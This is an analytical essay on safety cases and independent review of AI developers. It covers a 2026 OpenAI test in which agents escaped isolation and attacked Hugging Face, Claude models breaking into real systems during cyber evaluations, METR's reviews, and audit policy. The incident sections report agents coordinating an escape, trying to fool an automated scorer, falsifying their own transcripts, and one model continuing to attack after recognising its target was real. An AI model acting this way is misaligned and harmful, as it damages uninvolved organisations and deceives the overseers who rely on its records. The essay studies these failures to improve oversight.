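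The false assumption was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. With no other information, the formula for a clean record in the section on testing gives the fleet an 86% chance of five more clean years (30/35), and so a one in seven chance of a disaster. The record was also weaker evidence because the aircraft and its use had changed. Engineers had added hot-air ducting in about 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF had been flying its ageing Nimrods harder since the late 1990s.

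Nobody caught the mistake, partly because each organisation relied on the others to check. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have caught it, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

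Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) notes that an earlier inquiry had heard similar complaints about the railways. One witness said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when used properly. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 (UK MAA, *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave*, 2014).

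### What OpenAI assumed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model it had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

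According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents got out of the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had assumed that the environment cut them off from the internet. They had no direct internet access, but the argument for isolation also depended on the claim that nothing within their reach could connect to the internet for them. If someone had written that claim down, a reviewer could have asked about the shared service.

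OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

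The message board mattered because an agent that found a way out could tell all the others. Suppose each agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. If the agents couldn't communicate, that agent would probably be the only one to escape.

The third assumption was that the agents would attempt the task they were given. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model had also learned bad habits in training, where it sometimes earned rewards for cheating or breaking into parts of the system it wasn't supposed to use.

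OpenAI blames the incident on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Only the messages were a real surprise, though some OpenAI staff had seen them in May.

The two reports also differ on why the agents broke out. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove much of the reason to break out if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason.

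### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to reconstruct most of what its staff knew:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't | No response described |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board and the test behind it | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
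| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and told the company |

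The alert on 27 June worked, and staff traced the activity to the right test, saw what the agents were doing and let them continue. A week later they found a much more serious breach. They opened a security incident, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why agents communicating with one another mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

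OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. The alert on 19 July was about something unrelated that agents were doing to OpenAI itself. Staff then found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of those credentials after the attack.

### What the investigators couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used free access to OpenAI's models that they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them, mostly about what the agents did and why. The warnings in May, the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope. So there is independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the explanation of why nobody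 stopped them comes from OpenAI alone. (Cruise's regulators also depended on a company's account of its own accident.)

The evidence also had gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, most of which were missing a small part of the activity. In about 7% of them, an agent had falsified some of the record. Air crash investigators may find a flight recorder destroyed, but they don't have to check whether the aircraft altered the recording. All the falsification found in the transcripts was small and obvious, but the investigators couldn't rule out that other agents had falsified records in ways that were harder to detect.

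The three investigators couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The transcripts were too long for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, and they admit that these agents were often unreliable. Using GPT-5.6 Sol was probably unavoidable with so much to read, but it had also taken part in the attack and could share blind spots with the agents it was studying.

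OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of the investigation. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, in some drafting choices, they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

Haddon-Cave had less physical evidence, since most of the Nimrod's wreckage disappeared, but he had much more freedom. He examined 30 years of decisions and held primarily responsible for failures in the safety case eight managers at the three organisations. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence of America's National Transportation Safety Board. METR has called for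 fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether a company's fixes address them. It expects such investigations to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. It reported the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

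In each test, Claude had to break into an invented organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described everything as a simulation and Claude as having no internet access. But the test environment, run by the contractor Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

The three models involved behaved differently:

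- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged them.
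- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic sees these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information. This is reasonable for much of what happened, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which carried on after working out the truth. Anthropic also concedes that a human tester would probably have realized from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went that the exercise had gone wrong. The newest of the three models behaved best, but each faced a different test, so Anthropic is rightly cautious about calling this a trend.

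An engineer would notice that one mistake caused two safeguards to fail together, because both depended on there being no internet access. The network was supposed to keep Claude away from real systems. If it failed, Claude's own caution might still have prevented an attack, but Claude had been told there was no internet, which gave it a reason to dismiss the signs that its targets were real.

Anthropic could easily have prevented these incidents by trying to open a website from the test machine before the first run. The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic was first able to reach hadn't noticed either.

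### Tests as dangerous work

Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so they often switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have. They give a very capable model tools and tell it to attack something. An engineer would call this a hazardous operation, perhaps more hazardous than selling the finished product. They would want a hazard analysis, a check of the barriers before each test, and a named person with the authority to stop it.

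Neither company treated its tests this way. Anthropic explains that a test with only invented targets can appear low-risk because nothing in it is real. OpenAI relied on controls it had designed around its understanding of the threat at the time. A heading in its report on the attack still describes tests like this one as taking place in a "secure environment".

The weak points were also where one organisation's work met another's. BAE handed unfinished work to the ministry, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and OpenAI placed another company's software inside its boundary. A contractor that tests models for several developers could make the same mistake with each of them, so every customer should check the connection for itself. Anthropic has urged other developers to review their past tests.

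### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the whole family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that led the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where its models were running.

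Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt to training and changes to the company's organisation.

A pause helps only if the company fixes the cause before it restarts. OpenAI paused its tests in early July and closed the weaknesses it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

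The later changes go much further. OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one unknown flaw shouldn't be enough to let an agent out. This addresses the direct cause of the escape well, but the layers must be independent in practice as well as in the design.

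The plan also addresses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to all work in which a model has tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The June alert was real, so under this rule staff should have stopped the test. When OpenAI published the plan, it was still developing the rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who makes the final decision, so outsiders can't yet judge those rules.

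The causes in training will take longer to fix. OpenAI plans to discourage cheating with additional reward signals and to set thresholds at which it will intervene during a run, but it gives no results for these measures. The plan has no specific step for removing impossible tasks from tests, although OpenAI says it already tries to fix faulty tasks in training. OpenAI later proposed requiring a safety case before training continues, which would at least make someone write down the assumptions about isolation.

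*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) reports that IANS's advisers still wanted to know which standards, controls and governance structures the whole industry should adopt. The advisers are security specialists, but a safety engineer would have the same question, since OpenAI's new rules bind only OpenAI.

Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test transcripts, better investigation tools and more rigorous checks on its contractors. It also suggested telling models clearly which systems they may attack. The contractor checks address the main cause if they include testing the connection. Clearer instructions would also help, but a model may carry on after recognising a real target, as Opus 4.7 did.

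### How much a failure can prove

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection after studying this incident, and it hasn't said how often the system raises false alarms. If it flagged 1% of 30,000 harmless runs, staff would have 300 alerts to investigate and might start dismissing them. The hazards left open in Nimrod's safety case are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because nobody has counted the aircraft that had equally poor safety cases and never crashed.

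The public record also depends on which developers search for incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of an attack prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts, where it found its own incidents. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than either company.

Anthropic's count of 141,006 runs is unusually helpful because it includes the uneventful ones. There were six break-ins, a rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs. But four of the six came from the same test, and Anthropic didn't say how many times it ran that test. If it ran the test ten times, Claude attacked a real company in 40% of those runs, which the overall rate would not show.

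A single escape refutes the claim that agents *cannot* get out, but how strongly it counts against the claim that they rarely do depends on how many opportunities they had. OpenAI's 700 attackers should count as one failure, because they shared their discoveries. Suppose a developer had claimed that agents would escape in only 1 in 1,000 rounds of testing. If that were true, the chance of seeing any escape in 20 rounds would be about 2%, so one escape would be strong evidence against the claim. In 1,000 rounds the chance would be 63%, so one escape would be unsurprising. OpenAI hasn't published the number of rounds.

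## What independent assurance would require

OpenAI could leave the number of test rounds out of its report because nobody outside the company had the right to demand it. Most outside scrutiny of AI developers depends on the developer's permission. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. A university researcher who reads a system card owes the company nothing, but sees only what the company chose to publish. An engineer on the company's own safety team can see nearly everything, but works for people who want to launch the product.

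To judge a review, we need to know who paid for it, who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer could see and who controlled publication. We also need to know whether the reviewer had enough skill and time, and whether anyone could have stopped the AI system's release if the findings were bad.

### How older industries do it

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades independence by how much is at stake. An assessor examines the work on a safety function and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. The higher the safety integrity level, the further removed the assessor must be from the people who did the work:

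| Safety integrity level | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Another person |
| 2 | Another person, or another department if the design is unfamiliar or complex |
| 3 | Another department, or another organisation if the design is unfamiliar or complex |
| 4 | Another organisation |

The power-grid safeguard in the section on acceptable risk needed level 3, or level 4 if ten times as many people used the model. Because frontier models are both unfamiliar and complex, IEC 61508 would call for an outside organisation at either level. Nobody requires AI developers to follow this table, and the standard suits functions that engineers can specify much more precisely than a chatbot's. The standard also leaves a gap, because a company can usually hire whichever outside assessor it prefers.

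A British nuclear operator writes its own safety case and has staff from outside the project check it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then assesses the case and can refuse permission to start the reactor. Operators pay most of the regulator's costs, but they can't choose a more lenient one. An assessor's independence therefore seems to depend less on who pays it than on who chooses it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to do much of the checking and approve work on its behalf. These employees have excellent access and know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

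This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software, which relied on a single sensor, pushed the nose down in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had let MCAS move the tail further and act at lower speeds, but it didn't send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later told government investigators that they did not. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they perceived undue pressure. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees itself.

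The FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX, but some of the people who needed to know about MCAS didn't, so the power was of little use. An AI regulator would face the same danger if it could block a model but relied on the developer to explain what was wrong with it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has the longest record of outside review in AI. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

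Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, along with a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, who spent four person-months working mostly from public documents, had no comparable access. But METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. It also wanted outsiders to check the developer's claims and carry out their own assessments, starting from different ideas about what could go wrong.

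In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and a revision from March. It published both reviews and an appendix on the differences between them. Publishing both is useful because, if a developer fixes its report after seeing a critical draft, the final review alone can make it look as if the reviewer found little to criticise. METR also used evidence that didn't come from Anthropic, including its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

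METR's own evidence mattered in the next review. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. It objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The model's system card describes a staff survey of 16 people, in which one answer is 6% of the total.

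METR also noticed that Anthropic's argument covered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but not the danger if AI only made research much faster.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The second reason is weaker, since a company that had automated its research might well not disclose it. A safety engineer would say that the claim was probably true but the safety case had failed. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR reached the same verdict in its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

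METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. In October, it questioned the method used in the part on misalignment but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. For its November review, METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's research, KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader with only the public report could not have discovered this understatement.

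It's reasonable to ask whether a reviewer that keeps agreeing with the company would ever publish a serious disagreement. The November finding is fairly good evidence that METR would, since it came out when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### Conclusions without the evidence

METR published a second document on the same day, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

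METR's staff had worked on this for eleven weeks with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, but METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index because its access let it include unreleased models. Access also helped METR discount weak evidence. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

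Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR could still publish its overall conclusions. According to a German translation of its statement on the redactions, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Some of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

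Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would worsen the danger by giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

This is a serious argument for keeping the details from the public, but not for making METR the only outsider to see them. Nuclear and military safety cases contain secrets too, and officials with security clearance read them. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second team under the same confidentiality rules and let that team publish only whether it agrees. Two teams of AI researchers with similar views would make some of the same mistakes, but the public would no longer depend on METR's judgement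 alone.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought from reading the study that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic's critics can't settle the question because they can't see the evidence.

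### Reviewers inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement that gives reviewers more freedom to publish. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

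Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. It can still require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what it had to remove. These terms are clearly better than those of the acceleration study. How much METR can disclose still depends largely on how Anthropic interprets the categories, since a detail about a model's architecture could also be the reason the model is dangerous. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but one of its sources said Anthropic had since become more open.

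Anthropic is dividing its reviewers into three tiers. METR has the most access. Reviewers in the middle tier will see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything, so if they publish no criticism, that is little evidence that they found no problems. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

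Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to stationing government examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But Anthropic chose METR, whose main power is to publish, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can punish it.

The review team is also small by comparison. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right that they can't check everything, but they could still do valuable work by tracing a few randomly chosen safety claims back to the raw data. If a tenth of Anthropic's claims were wrong, METR would have an 88% chance of finding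 at least one wrong claim in a random sample of 20 (1 − 0.9^20), provided that tracing a wrong claim always revealed the error.

METR has shown how much a small team can find in a narrow area. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses.

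Access also creates a security risk, because a thief can steal a developer's secrets from a reviewer instead. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. This risk is one good reason to have reviewers work on the developer's own computers, but they then have to trust the developer not to watch what they are looking at.

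### Money, friends and favours

METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, which addresses the obvious worry that METR depends on the companies it reviews. The page adds that companies have given METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. Donors fund METR's work, and by August 2026 they had committed about $71 million in six months. By comparison, OpenAI made a small contribution to the Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

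This is a good answer to the suspicion that METR needs the companies' money, but METR still needs their cooperation. Only a developer can grant access to its unreleased models, so a developer that shut METR out would take away the work it is best known for. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR acknowledged that its work with non-public models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it shares a building with some developers' staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs a person's skills against possible bias.

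A rule against such connections would leave very few reviewers. Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety as well as on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. A reviewer could bring in people from other industries to ask awkward questions and AI specialists to explain the answers, much as the team that reviewed DeepMind's case did.

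Commercial ties are easier to avoid. Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet the first partner it announced, in September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal with Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Accenture's evaluators work for its AI business, Faculty, and some separation between them and the staff who sell Claude might help. Still, a critical report could make Claude harder for those staff to sell.

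### Four business days

Even a well-qualified reviewer with no conflicts of interest can do little in a week. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but it got only four. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions in which evaluators work. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

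Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Such short notice limits which questions a reviewer can investigate as well as how much testing it can do. In four days, a team can run and grade tests it has already prepared, but it has little time to find out whether an odd result came from a model deliberately underperforming or from a broken test.

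Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that insists on 20 days may get none, because the company can choose another evaluator or release the model without one. He thinks only a law can change this, by requiring outside evaluation and specifying how thorough it must be. A simpler first step would be for every evaluator to let a company cite its work only if the company also states how many days it allowed for the evaluation.

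### OpenAI's pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual". All three worried that their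 former colleagues would now be afraid to speak up.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. It also says it remains committed to outside evaluators and agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but gave no details.

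Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the evidence. Zvi finds the researchers more believable, but he is a longstanding critic of OpenAI and hasn't seen the evidence either. METR published its report on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the researchers went public, so OpenAI at least didn't stop METR from publishing on that subject.

Whichever account is true, a reviewer can't rely on what employees say if the employees don't know what they are allowed to share. If OpenAI is right, three people closely involved in safety work broke its rules on sensitive information, and clearer rules might have prevented that. If the researchers are right, the company punished them for helping a review it had invited. A written list of what staff may share with a reviewer would help in either case, especially if the company promised not to discipline anyone for sharing what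 was on it. Anthropic has told employees they can talk to the METR team much as they would to colleagues. METR has asked all developers to allow private interviews with staff, but these won't help much if employees expect their managers to guess who talked.

### What governments ask for

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord, promising to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that skips an audit may look bad, but no court can order one. The companies also choose their own auditors.

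NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluations. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models. Anthropic published system cards for new models in June, July and September 2026, so an auditor who came every January would have examined none of those models before release. The auditor could still check whether the company had followed its own rules for each release, which outsiders now have to take on trust.

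Two Californian bills take different approaches to auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, considering each body's independence from the AI industry. A certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits over harm its AI caused. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help a hospital find out whether an auditor had a bad record, but it would be little evidence that the auditor could test a frontier model.

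The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts, who must be competent and independent of any AI provider. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

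These rules let public authorities choose the reviewer, set the reviewer's access and stop a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would usually act after Europeans had started using it. The EU encourages large developers to hire outside evaluators but doesn't require all of them to. The Commission will also need enough specialists to use its powers, or it could end up depending on developers' explanations, as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

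In the United States, the power to stop a release remains mostly inside the companies. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy gives its chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust a say over big advances in capability. The Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. An internal veto can work, but the people who hold it need some information from sources other than the managers they might overrule.

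Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly in June 2026 that the government should be able to block AI model releases. Anthropic later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the bill would also make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. If Congress passed a similar bill, state audit requirements might be displaced.

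### Whether auditors should compete

SB 813 resembles a proposal from Fathom, a nonprofit. The government would set the outcomes AI systems must achieve and license private "independent verification organisations" to check whether systems achieve them. Developers who chose to take part would hire one of these organisations and gain partial protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a similar market in 2023.

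The case for such a market is that governments lack the expertise to test frontier models and change their rules too slowly. Private auditors could pay for specialists and compete to invent better tests, and the government could take away the licences of auditors that let dangerous systems through. Freedman also hopes that separating technical findings from political decisions would protect the findings from political influence. Hadfield and Clark would let the private regulators impose real penalties on developers, a power the Fathom proposal leaves out.

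Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, thinks auditors would compete to be fast, cheap and lenient. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency lost customers at once. Any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten an agency's survival.

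Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and holds a licence worth $100 million. A lenient audit adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would make the auditor lose its licence. The auditor then loses an average of $1 million a year by being lenient, but $5 million a year if it is strict and the developer leaves. Being strict would pay off only if the licence were worth more than $500 million. Scholl points out that financial auditors have faced much smaller penalties. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

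Ordinary customers may not correct the problem either. People who buy a building want a strict fire inspector because they could die in a fire. A company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient auditor and more features, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the system's customers.

If the government assigned auditors at random, a developer couldn't leave a strict one. In the example, the auditor would lose no money by being strict but would still lose $1 million a year by being lenient. Scholl replies that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But auditors could still compete if a regulator gave more work to those who find more faults. The regulator could measure this by planting flaws in test models, as the invented hospital did with its nurses. Auditors might get good at finding planted flaws and still miss real ones, but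 they would at least compete on detection instead of price.

Scholl makes a strong case against letting developers choose their auditors, but he doesn't show that a government inspectorate would do better. The FAA is a government agency with no competitors, and it still lost track of MCAS. A regulator could combine the two approaches by assigning private auditors and keeping a small expert team of its own to repeat some of their work.

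The table sets each requirement against what was in place by early November 2026.

| Requirement | What is in place |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's income doesn't depend on the developer | METR takes donations and no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens. Accenture also has a commercial deal with Anthropic. |
| Someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer | Only in the EU, where the Commission can appoint its own experts. Elsewhere, developers choose. |
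| The reviewer can see the evidence it needs | Six METR employees have staff-level access at Anthropic, except to customer data, legal advice and model architecture. OpenAI has promised more access. |
| The reviewer controls what it publishes | METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions that it may dispute. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission. |
| The reviewer is competent | No common qualification exists, and the field has a few dozen organisations. |
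| The reviewer has enough time | No binding minimum. AEF-1 suggests that 20 business days are often necessary, and SecureBio had four for GPT-6 Astra. |
| Staff can speak freely to the reviewer | Anthropic encourages it. Three former OpenAI researchers say they lost their jobs partly over such contact, which OpenAI denies. |
| Someone outside the company can stop a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, but no approval is needed beforehand. METR has no veto at Anthropic. |
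| The law requires regular audits | Not yet. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and the White House accord is voluntary. |
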